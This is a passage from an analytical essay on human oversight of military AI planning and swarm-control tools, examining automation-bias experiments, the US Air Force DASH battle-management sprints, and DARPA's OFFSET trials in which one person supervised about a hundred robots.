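The traditional team began with a similar strategy but had to abandon it as it lost expensive ships and aircraft. Only the mosaic team achieved its objectives. But the two teams also had different forces, and no mosaic team played without the software, so the result doesn't show that the mosaic players were right to accept the software's plans so readily. In the third game, traditional players who had played before found another way to free themselves from detail, by leaving more of the tactics to subordinate crewed units. This narrowed the gap in how many actions the two teams could mount at once, until losses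 forced the traditional players to think about tactics again.

More recent designs differ in how much choice they leave the commander. *AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) describes unfinished work at the U.S. Army Cyber Institute on a tool that would let commanders explore COAs during live operations. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) proposes software that compares COAs in a simulated wargame and recommends the "optimal" one. It would judge them on probability of success, expected damage and reliability, and explain to the commander how it made each prediction. The explanation could help her find a mistake in the recommended plan, but calling that plan optimal gives her even less reason to ask about the others than a figure of merit does.

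### Experiments on machine advice

The wargames could not distinguish justified trust from automation bias, because nobody knew which plans the commanders should have accepted. Psychological experiments can do this by giving people advice that the researchers know to be right or wrong. They can also detect the opposite error, algorithm aversion, in which people reject good advice because it comes from a machine.

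In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; published in *International Studies Quarterly* in 2024), Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether each pictured aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They then usually received advice from what the researchers described as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer. The researchers varied whether the adviser was well tested or still in training, and whether the advice was correct.

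Participants changed their answers in 23 percent of the trials with advice. When the advice came from AI, the estimated chance of switching was 20 percent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 percent for those with a moderate amount, and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it.

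However, someone who switches to a correct answer has used the advice well, so switching is not the same as automation bias. Participants also had good reason to want help, since they averaged 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, hardly better than guessing. The study shows who is most open to influence from AI, but its switching rates do not measure how often that influence did harm.

For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. On the easier pictures, where participants could check the answer for themselves, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of trials, compared with 9.0 percent for the public group. Those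 percentages include trials in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the estimates were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public group, after adjusting for practice scores and other differences.

Cadets also paid more attention to the adviser's credentials. They switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was well tested as when it was still in training, but whether it was a human or a machine made little difference to them. Commanders should treat planning software in roughly the same way. The study can't show that military education was the reason, because cadets volunteered for the survey, took it three years after the public did, and already knew more about AI.

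Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials, and conclude that algorithm aversion was much more common than automation bias. This figure looks misleading. The 236 cadets each saw five easier pictures and got AI advice on about 44 percent of them, so there should have been about 519 trials with advice. The researchers counted 516, so their total seems to include trials in which the cadet and the AI agreed from the start. Because they defined following advice as switching to it, a cadet who started with the right answer and kept it would count as rejecting correct advice. Cadets got 77 percent of their practice pictures right, so this must have happened often.

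Better evidence of aversion comes from Israel. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, used a replica of a real AI targeting system. According to its abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), 2,015 Israeli military personnel took part in two experiments. Shereshevsky, who did the research with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, describes the results in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from human officers than when it came from the AI system, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

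This study has a much larger military sample than West Point's and poses a more realistic decision. It shows that soldiers don't automatically defer to a machine, at least when an experiment asks them to consider a strike and its likely victims. It doesn't show whether their caution was a mistake, since that depends on how reliable the AI's intelligence was compared with the officers'. A survey also can't easily reproduce the pressure of reviewing recommendations for weeks during a war. Shereshevsky calls it a single study with clear limitations.

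In Australia, officer trainees seemed to ignore the machine altogether. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested 81 of them in 2024. Each trainee played the operator of a remote weapon, watched 12 short videos and decided in each whether to shoot a person approaching friendly troops. Some videos labeled objects on the screen as an AI system would, and some of the labels were wrong. Neither correct nor incorrect labels made a statistically significant difference to whether trainees made the right decision, but what the person was carrying often did.

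The researchers had warned the trainees that labels could be wrong, which may explain part of the result. With only 81 participants, the experiment could also have missed a moderate effect. Another plausible explanation, offered by Dobos and colleagues, is that people trust their own eyes, since a trainee who can see a rifle doesn't need a label to identify it.

A commander reviewing a COA can check whether it breaks one of her rules, but she can't see that a plan for 40 drones has a 70 percent chance of success the way she could see a rifle. This may be why the wargame players accepted plans so easily while participants in these experiments often resisted advice. Or the players may have cared less because nobody would die if they were wrong. The experiments don't show which explanation is right, because their participants never had to choose among complex plans.

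They also mostly do not address Talbert's argument. An aircraft was either friendly or hostile, and a participant could always choose to shoot or hold fire. A commander, by contrast, could be as well calibrated as the best West Point cadet and still choose badly because the software had left out the plan she needed.

Senior officers, who are the people most likely to choose among large operational plans, might behave differently from cadets. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about what shapes their trust in AI for strategic decisions. But the survey measured attitudes, and an officer who expresses caution about AI may still pick the highest-scoring plan when tired.

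### Remedies

Explanations have the most direct experimental support. In the Israeli research, giving participants more detailed information eliminated the difference between their responses to human and AI intelligence. An earlier controlled study by National Intelligence University (2023) found that experienced professionals performed cognitive tasks more accurately when AI agents gave more explainable recommendations, although self-described experts engaged reluctantly with the more sophisticated algorithms.

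The accuracy result is more encouraging than the Israeli one. An explanation that leads people to approve more AI-recommended strikes has made them more willing to use the system, but some of the additional strikes may be mistakes. Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that explanations that are too simple or too hard to follow can increase misplaced trust, particularly among people who know little about AI. The most effective designs get users to check the machine's output themselves. For a course of action, the system might let the commander remove a relay drone and see whether the plan still works, which would teach her more than reading why the drone is there.

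How software presents its recommendations can also affect whether people accept them. National Intelligence University found that people who considered themselves nonexperts were significantly more likely to accept an AI agent's recommendations when the agent presented them differently each time. A junior officer with no planning staff could easily consider herself a nonexpert. If varying the presentation makes her more likely to accept a plan, her acceptance is a poor measure of the plan's quality.

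Another remedy is to have people decide before they see the machine's advice. Everyone in the aircraft experiments did this, which may have helped them resist wrong answers. But the experiments had no comparison group that saw the advice first, so they couldn't measure how much it helped. Talbert proposes a milder version, in which an analyst sees the AI's recommendation first but its confidence score only after recording an initial judgment. The wargames could similarly hide the figure of merit until players had ranked the three COAs themselves. This would add perhaps a few minutes per turn, and any disagreement between the players' ranking and the figure of merit would give them something specific to investigate.

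Neither measure would bring back a plan that the software had left out. To address this, Talbert wants military doctrine to require systems to show competing hypotheses, alternative targets or explicit uncertainty, even when this takes longer. A planning system could follow the same principle by offering its highest-scoring COA and two substantially different ones, perhaps one that uses half the forces and one that attacks from another direction. None of the experiments above tested this, and the wargames always offered three COAs without varying how different they were. Clark and colleagues' deterministic model would have been well suited to a test in which some cells received the three highest-scoring plans and others received three contrasting ones. The organizers could then have compared how the chosen plans performed and how often players asked for something else.

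## Machine speed and human review in Air Force planning experiments

The mosaic wargames used a crude stand-in for the planning software. Since April 2025, the US Air Force has tested working prototypes against its own battle managers, the people who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight. It calls these experiments the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). The software produced plans in seconds, while people took a quarter of an hour. Some tools produced far more plans than anyone could check.

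Each sprint lasts about two weeks and takes place at an unclassified site in Las Vegas. Software teams, mostly from companies, work alongside battle managers, writing a tool for one part of the job and revising it as the battle managers try it. The Air Force chooses the part from a model that divides command and control into 52 kinds of decision. Thirteen of them belong to battle management, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces* (2025). The 2025 sprints covered three consecutive decisions: whether and how to act on something such as an unidentified ship, which weapon or other means to use, and how to build a full COA around that choice.

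Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* describes the goal as an AI staff officer that drafts plans while people still give the orders. Clark and colleagues wanted their control system to do much the same work. The forces in the Air Force scenarios were less like a mosaic, since they included destroyers and missile-defense batteries. The series also supports the Pentagon's plan for one network across all the services, while mosaic warfare assumes that the enemy will break such a network.

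The organizers wrote the scenarios, which set the tasks and the available forces. Software did part of the estimating and generated the options, and battle managers chose among them. No real aircraft were flying, but the battle managers had to adjust when the organizers announced a closed airfield or a delay.

### Three sprints in 2025

DASH 1, in April, tested tools for deciding which actions were possible, permissible and desirable. Four companies and a team of military coders took part, with American and Canadian battle managers. The battle managers first worked through a combat scenario with their usual equipment, then a similar one with the new tools. Henley (2025), in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, reported that average decision time fell sevenfold and that the software produced three times as many valid solutions, with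 errors comparable to people's. Because the battle managers used the new tools second, practice may explain some of the improvement in speed.

DASH 2 tested the choice of weapon in July. Six companies and one military team built tools that gave battle managers a ranked list of what they could use against a target, often with reasons. Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force representative on the team that runs the series, told reporters that the software took roughly eight seconds to produce 10 courses of action, while people took about 16 minutes to produce three. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) converts this into a 400-fold difference in plans per second.

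Other official figures for the same sprint are hard to reconcile with that one. In *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025), Colonel John Ohlund, the team's director, told DefenseScoop that the machines were 16 times faster, although eight seconds is 120 times faster than 16 minutes. He also said that two companies' tools had each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, which is about 300 per problem, or 30 times the number General Claude gave. The two officers may have been describing different tools, or a "solution" may have meant something smaller than a COA, such as one weapon paired with one target.

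In DASH 3, in September, people and software produced complete COAs for problems ranging from planning an airstrike to protecting a disabled, drifting Navy ship. Six companies and a military team supplied the tools, and British operators joined the Americans and Canadians. Software produced COAs in under a minute, compared with around 19 minutes for people. According to Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, 97 percent of the best tool's COAs were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 percent of the human-made ones.

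### How good the plans were

The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (September 2025) described the software's accuracy in DASH 2 as "on par with human performance". Later that month, however, General Claude said that some of the software's courses of action weren't completely viable. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gave the example of a weapon with an infrared sensor that the software had chosen for cloudy weather, when cloud can hide the heat such sensors detect. He thought two weeks had been too short to build in the necessary checks, and wanted a human in the loop for the foreseeable future.

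Both descriptions can be accurate, because people also make unworkable plans. But software with the same error rate as people can leave a commander with many more errors to find. Suppose 30 percent of plans are unworkable, whether people or software make them. A human team that makes three plans for each of 20 problems will produce 18 unworkable ones, while a tool that makes 6,000 plans in total will produce 1,800.

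The software's errors may also be more alike than those of staff officers, one of whom may remember the clouds when another forgets them. The Department of War says that one change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90. If so, a single fault caused more than two-thirds of that tool's invalid recommendations. A programmer can remove most of the errors by repairing that fault, but until someone finds it, it may spoil every plan of a certain kind that a commander receives on the same day.

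The DASH 3 figures look much better for the software, but they compare the best tool with people's typical performance. Some of the best tool's lead over the other tools could be luck. If all seven tools produced valid plans 85 percent of the time, and evaluators scored 30 plans from each, the top scorer would average about 93 percent. Luck of that size cannot explain the gap between the best tool's 97 percent and the human crews' 48 percent. Still, a comparison with the best human crew would have been fairer.

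Ohlund told Breaking Defense about other limits, reported in *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. The organizers deliberately put the operators under stress and gave them an hour to solve problems outside their normal training. One operator was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The operators and the software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, including tables of missiles and jammers, and the operators forgot some of it. The company that scored 97 percent had cleaned up every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance for its software. Its score therefore depended partly on human preparation, which a headquarters might not have time for when the situation changes.

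General Claude's example of a bad plan from DASH 2 was bad because of the weather. DASH 3 did not fully test whether the tools had overcome that weakness, because its simulation could not fully include weather. People instead announced weather effects manually, a practice known as white carding, so a tool could score well without working out for itself how clouds would affect a sensor.

The scoring is also hard to judge. Henley reported in *Optimizing decision advantage through human-machine team experimentation* that the organizers of a forerunner to the series in September 2024 considered speed, correctness, completeness, user experience and whether the software could measure utility, cost and risk. For DASH 3, the Air Force has not published how many plans the evaluators scored, what made a plan valid, or whether the evaluators knew which plans came from machines. A valid plan may also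 be a poor one, such as an airstrike that uses up missiles the commander will need the next day. Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military Decision Making Process*, warns against relying too much on numerical measures and cites the American "body count" in Vietnam.

Even so, a gap of 49 percentage points is too large to dismiss. In war, tired people would also face unfamiliar problems with too little time, and software will probably draft better plans than many of them. But the same people would have to check the software's plans. An airman who knows nothing about electronic warfare would struggle to notice that a plan uses the wrong jammer. A staff sergeant in DASH 2 liked seeing options he wouldn't have considered, but told DefenseScoop that he lacked the training to fully use the other services' systems.

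Major General Luke Cropsey, who manages the Air Force's command-and-control programs, would keep the uses of AI narrow so that people keep a "fairly good intuition" of what the results should look like, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*. The problems in DASH 3 were broader, combining air, sea, space and electronic warfare. That breadth made the software very useful, but it also made the software's plans harder for any one person to check.

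### The experiments of 2026

In May 2026 the Air Force combined the three functions in one experiment, the Multi-Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (MASH). Six companies and a military team took part again, and members of the Space Force joined the battle managers. Each simulation linked three tools from different companies. The first recommended actions against a target, the second ranked the means of carrying them out, and the third added supporting forces.

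The Air Force released no validity figures with its account of the event. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that analysis was continuing and that early trends resembled those of the earlier sprints (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, 2026). Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager, gave the most useful figure in Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*. He said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking, but completed five or six in that time with the software.

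This is one officer's recollection, but it suggests how much the software's speed helps the people using it. Five or six taskings in 50 to 60 minutes is roughly ten minutes each. If the software took one of those minutes, as in DASH 3, people spent the other nine reading, discussing and deciding. Software ten times faster would then save them less than a minute per tasking. To go much faster, they would have to spend less time on each plan or handle some plans without looking at them.

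Linking the tools also lets errors build up. If each of three tools is right 90 percent of the time and their mistakes are independent, all three will be right for only 73 percent of plans. At 97 percent each, the figure is 91 percent. An action that the first tool fails to recommend never reaches the other two, so a person who reads only the finished COAs cannot tell that it was possible.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Call 02 DASH* (2026) continued the series in July, inviting companies to build tools for positioning and supplying forces. It offered at most $36,000 per award, so these are still cheap prototypes. In September, Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* described the latest sprint, in which a member of the Space Force led the crew and the organizers changed the rules of engagement mid-scenario. The Air Force again gave no figures for speed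 or validity. Ohlund said it was moving toward ambiguous problems with no perfect answer, which will make it harder to score plans as simply valid or invalid.

### Fifty hours of checking

Two of the DASH 2 tools each produced 6,000 solutions in one hour. Checking that many for 30 seconds each would take 50 hours, so keeping up with either tool would take 50 people working without a break. Thirty seconds is optimistic, because the human teams in General Claude's comparison took more than five minutes to make each plan, and a reviewer might need two minutes just to compare a weapon's sensor with the forecast. At two minutes per solution, the checking would take 200 hours.

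A single battle manager handling 20 problems an hour has three minutes for each. If she spends 30 seconds on each solution, she can look at six out of 300, or 2 percent, with no time left to decide which she prefers. The software must therefore also select which solutions she sees. The DASH 2 tools did this by ranking their recommendations according to the commander's intent and the changing situation. More accurate software would produce fewer bad plans but would not give her time to review more plans.

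Arguably, nobody needs to read the other 294 plans. Many are probably slight variations on one another, and a driver doesn't inspect every route that a navigation app rejects. On this view, the battle manager has to check only the plans her side will carry out, which takes ten minutes of the hour if there is one plan for each of 20 problems.

This reply holds for bad plans, since people can check every plan they carry out as long as there aren't too many. But they can't check whether the software has passed over a better one, which worried the organizers from the start. Colonel Christopher Cannon, who led the team before Ohlund, said after the 2024 forerunner that they didn't want the machine to ignore good options that were physically possible and tactically sound. The reply also fails if commanders use the software's speed to carry out more plans. Ohlund said that the output of DASH 2 would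 let them execute multiple kill chains at once. A reviewer who takes 30 seconds per plan can approve at most 120 an hour.

Ohlund has raised the possibility of such a limit himself, asking in Osborn's *Air Force AI Shortens Targeting Attack from 10 Minutes to 10 Seconds* (2026) whether operators will reach a point where the machine has to absorb much of the additional information for them. His definitions of the loop terms allow for this. In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, he says that a human in the loop helps create the decision, while for a human on the loop, the computer makes all the recommendations, sets the priorities and arranges the sequence, and the person makes "some final decisions". By this definition, unlike the usual one, a commander who picks from six top-ranked plans is already on the loop, even if nothing happens without her approval.

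### Sampling, classes and limits

The simplest way to reduce checking is to review a random sample, which works well for common faults. Suppose a fault like the one in DASH 2 spoils 20 percent of a tool's plans. A sample of 20 plans takes ten minutes to check and has about a 99 percent chance of including at least one bad plan, though the reviewer still has to recognize it.

Rare faults are much harder to find. If six of the 6,000 plans would hit a clinic, she would have to check about 2,400 plans to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of the six. That would take 20 hours. A sample can also go out of date when clouds move in.

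A reviewer who reads only a sample of the plans can judge whether the tool is reliable enough to use, but nobody judges most of the individual plans. That is reasonable for refueling schedules but much harder to defend for strikes, where a tool that is acceptable on average can still choose a wrong target and endanger the people who live beside it. Sampling may be more useful for the plans that the software rejects. Reading 20 of those each day would take ten minutes, endanger nobody, and show the commander whether the ranking regularly discards plans she would have liked.

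A commander can also approve a class of actions at once. The captain on the island in the earlier example might allow uncrewed aircraft to jam any military radar on the far shore until four in the morning. She could spend twenty minutes on that decision, far longer than on any single plan, and it would cover hundreds of plans. Armed forces already do this with standing orders, and air-defense crews do it when they switch a system to an automatic mode.

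Her judgment then depends on whether the definition of the class covers everything that would matter to her. Jamming radars is a good candidate because the cases are similar and a mistake rarely kills anyone. "Vehicles near the front" would be a bad class for strikes because it includes ambulances. A person or software must also decide whether each case belongs to the class. If software decides, the captain has approved jamming military radars, but the aircraft will jam anything the software identifies as one, correctly or not. One bad approval can also cause many mistakes. If, on a sunny morning, she approves infrared weapons for use against trucks, every such attack may go wrong once the sky clouds over, unless the class expires or includes the weather as a condition.

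Commanders can limit in advance what the software may propose. A commander might rule out crewed aircraft, strikes within 500 meters of a clinic, and any plan with less than a 75 percent chance of success. The DASH 1 tools had to keep their recommendations within constraints such as the rules of engagement. Ohlund expects that senior leaders may want to limit the machine for ethical and moral decisions.

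If the software proposes something the captain never imagined, a system that acts only within approved classes will refer it to her, while a system that only obeys limits will go ahead. Limits are therefore a weak substitute for review when the software is supposed to be inventive, as in mosaic warfare. They work better as a filter before review, but a filter that removes 90 percent of 6,000 solutions still leaves 600, which take five hours to check.

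Setting limits early gives a commander time to think and to consult a lawyer, but she knows less about the situation than she will later. This problem came up in the latest DASH sprint, when the rules of engagement changed partway through. After such a change, someone has to add the new rule to every tool and find the plans that people approved under the old one. Software also needs data to apply a limit. For example, it can't apply "Never use an infrared sensor through cloud" without a current weather report.

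The three methods can support one another. Suppose that limits remove the forbidden plans, and that 14 of the hour's 20 problems fall into classes the commander has approved. She then has ten minutes for each of the other six, instead of three. But the software may treat a hard case as routine, for example by counting a hospital's generator truck as a military vehicle, and the case would then never reach her. She could use some of the time saved to check a sample of the 14 for that mistake.

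## One person supervising a hundred robots in DARPA's swarm trials

The Air Force experiments ended once a battle manager chose a plan, but in a mosaic force someone would also have to supervise the units carrying it out. Clark and colleagues expected the control system to keep each commander's force small enough to manage. The number of units one commander can manage depends on what they can do on their own and how she directs them. Most early simulations had put the limit at about a dozen vehicles or fewer. In November 2021, a DARPA program had one person at a time supervise a fleet of roughly a hundred small drones and ground robots, some of them simulated, in a mock town.

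### Fan-out

Fan-out is the number of robots one person can supervise effectively. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich estimated it from neglect time and interaction time. Neglect time is how long a robot can work alone before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long a person needs to get the robot working properly again.

Fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

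Suppose a robot can work alone for five minutes and each intervention takes 30 seconds. Fan-out is then 300 ÷ 30 + 1, or 11. After helping one robot, the operator has five minutes to help ten others before the first needs her again.

Better robots don't always let one operator use more of them. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot that takes its instructions in formal logic. It might work alone for a long time, but writing the instructions could take so long that the operator gains nothing. A slow robot also has a long neglect time, because it takes longer to reach the next obstacle. And if a task has only two targets, the operator may have no use for a third robot, even if she could supervise more.

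The operator could supervise at most eleven robots, and only if the robots needed help in perfect rotation and the operator never rested. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, cite research showing that people perform significantly worse when busy more than 70 percent of the time. In this example, seven robots would keep the operator busy 64 percent of the time and eight would do so 73 percent of the time, so seven is a more realistic limit.

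Cummings and Mitchell also added waiting time to the formula. A drone may wait because the operator is busy with another one, or because she hasn't noticed that it needs her. The second kind of delay comes from a loss of situation awareness, which means perceiving what matters, understanding it and anticipating what will happen next. Their revised formula is:

Fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

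If each robot in the example waits an average of 20 seconds, fan-out falls from 11 to 7. If it waits 85 seconds, fan-out is less than 4. These reductions of 36 and 67 percent match the range Cummings and Mitchell calculated from an experiment. In it, twelve people, most with military or flying experience, each supervised four simulated drones attacking air defenses. Lost awareness caused 63 percent of the waiting when the mission plan changed seven times in half an hour, and 72 percent when it changed 13 times.

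The experiment compared four levels of automation. At one level, the software pointed out upcoming busy periods and suggested ways to spread out the work. Operators became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they neglected the drones. At the highest level, the operator was on the loop: the drones armed and fired by themselves unless she vetoed it within 30 seconds. Waiting reduced capacity least at this level, but still by 36 percent. Only three people used each level, so the differences between levels are much less certain than the general finding that people overlook drones that need help.

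### The exercise at Fort Campbell

DARPA's OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics program (OFFSET) held six field exercises in towns the US military had built for training. Adams, Hamell and Walker describe how their team fared in the last exercise, at Fort Campbell, in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (2023). The team used small commercial robots costing roughly $750 to $3,900 each. One person, called the swarm commander, directed them from indoors with no view of the town, using a virtual-reality headset that showed a three-dimensional model of it.

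The robots had to gather intelligence, find a high-value target and secure it. Printed codes stood in for civilians, enemies and explosives. Some of the codes had radio beacons that could put a robot out of play until a "medic" revived it.

Two people took turns as swarm commander. Both had helped develop the system and been on the team since 2017. Adams and colleagues collected workload data in 12 shifts, four of which took place in a hotel conference room with only simulated vehicles because it was raining. On the main days at Fort Campbell, the team fielded 81 to 93 physical vehicles and added 30 to 125 simulated ones.

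"One person, a hundred robots" slightly exaggerates what one commander did in the trials. On November 16, one commander launched 74 different physical vehicles in 35 minutes. After the team added 30 simulated vehicles, the commander deployed 103 different vehicles, though not all at once. The next day, more than 100 vehicles had tasks at the same time, but all of them were simulated. The largest fleet, on November 18, had 140 physical and 50 simulated vehicles, and two commanders ran it, each taking half of the team's area.

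To measure workload, the researchers recorded each commander's heart rate, breathing, posture and voice, as well as the noise in the room. Every five seconds, an algorithm combined these measurements into an estimate of overall workload, with 60 or more out of 100 counting as overload. The commanders also rated their own workload, stress and fatigue about every ten minutes.

Of 12,181 usable workload estimates, 377 (3.1 percent) indicated overload, equivalent to about 31 minutes in 17 hours. Overload occurred in eight of the 12 shifts, and the longest spell lasted four minutes and 15 seconds. The commanders' own workload ratings were generally lower than the algorithm's estimates.

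These figures are less precise than they look. No eye tracker would fit with the headset, so the researchers could not measure visual workload and instead used average values from a model of one person supervising one aircraft. This is a serious weakness because following a swarm is largely visual work, and an average does not show the moments when there is too much to watch. The microphone and noise meter also failed at times. Stress raised the commanders' heart and breathing rates, which probably made their physical workload look higher than it was.

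### What caused the overload

The shift on November 16 had the most overload estimates. Visitors were watching, and the team wanted to keep as many vehicles moving as possible. During the visit, about 16 percent of the workload estimates indicated overload. Vehicles blocked one another near the launch area, and the commander wrote new orders to clear the jam instead of waiting for it to clear without intervention. Workload also rose when the commander was trying to determine which vehicles were still available or preparing orders for large groups.

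But overload did not always increase with the number of robots. The longest spell of overload came on November 17, when the mobile network kept failing and the commander was trying to get orders through to just 30 simulated vehicles. The shift with the highest share of overload estimates, 9.5 percent, took place in the hotel and involved 26 simulated vehicles.

Network trouble also left the commanders at times without current drone positions. In high winds on November 17, drones of one older model began falling just after launch, while the display was not receiving their positions. The commander had to restore the data before ordering the rest of them home. During another failure, the positions on the display were at least half a minute old. "We were flying blind," one commander recalled, but the team kept assigning tasks.

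### Calling plays

The commanders managed so many robots by giving orders to groups. In Oregon State University's *How many robots can a single human supervise?*, Adams compares these orders to the plays a quarterback calls in American football. The commander might order surveillance of a building. Software then chose nearby vehicles with the right cameras, and each vehicle planned its own route. A drone with a low battery could request a replacement. The team also wrote mission plans in advance, so one signal from the commander could start several plays.

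Fan-out then counts groups instead of robots. If the operator in the earlier example can look after 11 groups of ten robots, she is supervising 110 robots. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), which describes another OFFSET system, also notes that sending one command to many robots cuts the interaction time for each. *Scale-Invariant Specifications for Human-Swarm Systems* (2022) describes a third approach, in which the user marks on a touchscreen how the swarm should spread out and the robots arrange themselves to match.

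One person can supervise a hundred robots only if the robots rarely need individual help. If each of the 110 robots needed one 30-second intervention an hour, those interventions alone would take 55 minutes. One commander in OFFSET had to step in when the software assigned a mixture of real and simulated drones to the same job. The commander had to pick out the simulated ones by hand, knowing that launching a real drone by mistake could endanger the safety crew, and described feeling "red lined" when the automatic assignment couldn't be trusted.

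The commander called plays and could choose individual vehicles, but normally left that choice to the software, along with the vehicles' routes and battery changes. The display hid objects it ranked as less relevant, though the commander could bring them back. In earlier exercises, live video had been of little use outdoors because the pictures were poor and the connections unreliable. Vehicles inside buildings usually had no connection at all.

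When a robot found an enemy at Fort Campbell, the commander saw an icon on a map. The software only had to read a printed code and look up its meaning, so the commander did not have to check what the robots reported. This was partly why one person could supervise so many. In a real town, the software would have to tell a rifle from a shovel, and the commander would sometimes want to see the robot's camera image. Adams and colleagues expect that recognition errors, or even a few live video feeds, could add to the workload.

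### Who was in command

DARPA supplied the scenario and its objectives, and the team decided which vehicles to field. Team members wrote mission plans beforehand that set out the main options, and they tested the plans in a simulator. During a shift, the swarm commander decided when to start each phase and which extra plays to call, although another team member often gave instructions about both. The robots steered around obstacles, while the commander made other adjustments by redirecting or stopping them.

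A swarm commander who simply passed on instructions was controlling rather than commanding by Pigeau and McCann's definition, despite the title. The commander also relied on other people, who ran the software that sent out the orders, watched for safety problems, changed batteries and walked through the launch area to revive drones.

OFFSET resembled a mosaic force because its vehicles were cheap and varied, and its software matched them to tasks by capability and distance. But the software did not draft whole plans for the commander to compare. The system also relied on a central network. When that failed, operations often stopped while people restarted it, whereas a mosaic force is supposed to divide into smaller groups and carry on.

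### Manageable workload and good decisions

Results from two developers who used the interface for three to eight hours a week show what skilled people can do with a system they know intimately, but not how a newly trained lieutenant would manage. The exercise also didn't compare 20, 50 and 100 robots under the same conditions, since the weather, network and mission plan changed from shift to shift, so it can't establish how workload grows with the size of the fleet.

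The enemies were also printed codes, which could put a robot out of play but couldn't jam a radio, hide among civilians or learn the drones' usual routes. Nobody had to decide whether to kill a person. If each of 100 armed drones found one possible target an hour, and the commander took two minutes to judge each, she would have 200 minutes of work every hour. Under the fan-out formula, she could supervise about 31 drones (60 ÷ 2 + 1), with no time for anything else.

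An acceptable workload also doesn't guarantee that a person knows what is happening. In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, operators who lost awareness left drones waiting for attention. A heart-rate sensor could easily record these waits as quiet periods. Researchers can test awareness more directly by asking questions during the task. *Experimental Evaluation of Pilot Visual Response To Understand Situational Awareness* describes an experiment in which researchers asked pilots where their drones were and timed how quickly they looked at the right place. A similar test at Fort Campbell would have been a useful check on the workload figures.

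Displays can also help with awareness. *FleetScape* (2026), which presents a mixed-reality table for supervising drones, argues that separate camera feeds, data panels and flat maps make it hard to form a coherent picture of a fleet. The OFFSET team built its three-dimensional display for much the same reason.

### When the size of the fleet changes

Much fan-out research assumes a fixed number of robots, but units in a mosaic force could move from one commander to another whenever communications changed. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, tested how people cope with such changes. They showed 34 online participants seven-second clips of four to 24 colored drones. One drone vanished during each clip, and participants had to name its color and rate their workload.

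Adding or removing two drones between clips made little difference to accuracy. But after an increase of eight or more, people did worse than when they had been watching the larger number all along, and after an equally large drop they did better. When the number fell only slightly, people still tended to report a high workload.

This is a problem for a lieutenant who suddenly takes over eight boats from a captain who has lost contact with them. He may be worst at spotting trouble in the first moments, when he also knows least about what the boats were doing. But the evidence is only suggestive. The participants were members of the public who watched dots and gave no orders, and Hunt and colleagues point out that software could do most of this monitoring. Real operators would spend more time assigning tasks and dealing with unfamiliar problems.

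### Giving orders in plain language

The Pentagon is now trying to make it easier for one person to direct many vehicles. In January 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which brings commercial technology into the US military, helped launch a $100 million competition for an "Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator". According to Defense Daily's *DIU, DAWG, Navy Launch $100 Million Challenge For Autonomous System Control*, the software should turn a commander's intent, given by voice, text or touch, into machine actions. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that each drone currently needs at least one trained operator for all but the most basic tasks. The orchestrator is supposed to let a service member without special training direct a group of them.

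DIU wants people to give orders in "plain language that expresses desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities". These orders would resemble the task orders in the mosaic proposal, except that the commander would speak them instead of filling in a form.

So far the evidence for these systems comes from announcements and demonstrations. NextGen Defense describes one such system, Scout AI's Fury, which takes spoken commands, assigns roles to air and ground vehicles and adjusts their tasks as they work. A demonstration like this can show that the software can carry out an order, but not how many vehicles one person could supervise for three hours or how often that person would miss a mistake. Earlier American swarm events have the same limitation. One used about a dozen boats in very simple maneuvers, and another used choreographed flights (Defense One, 2026).

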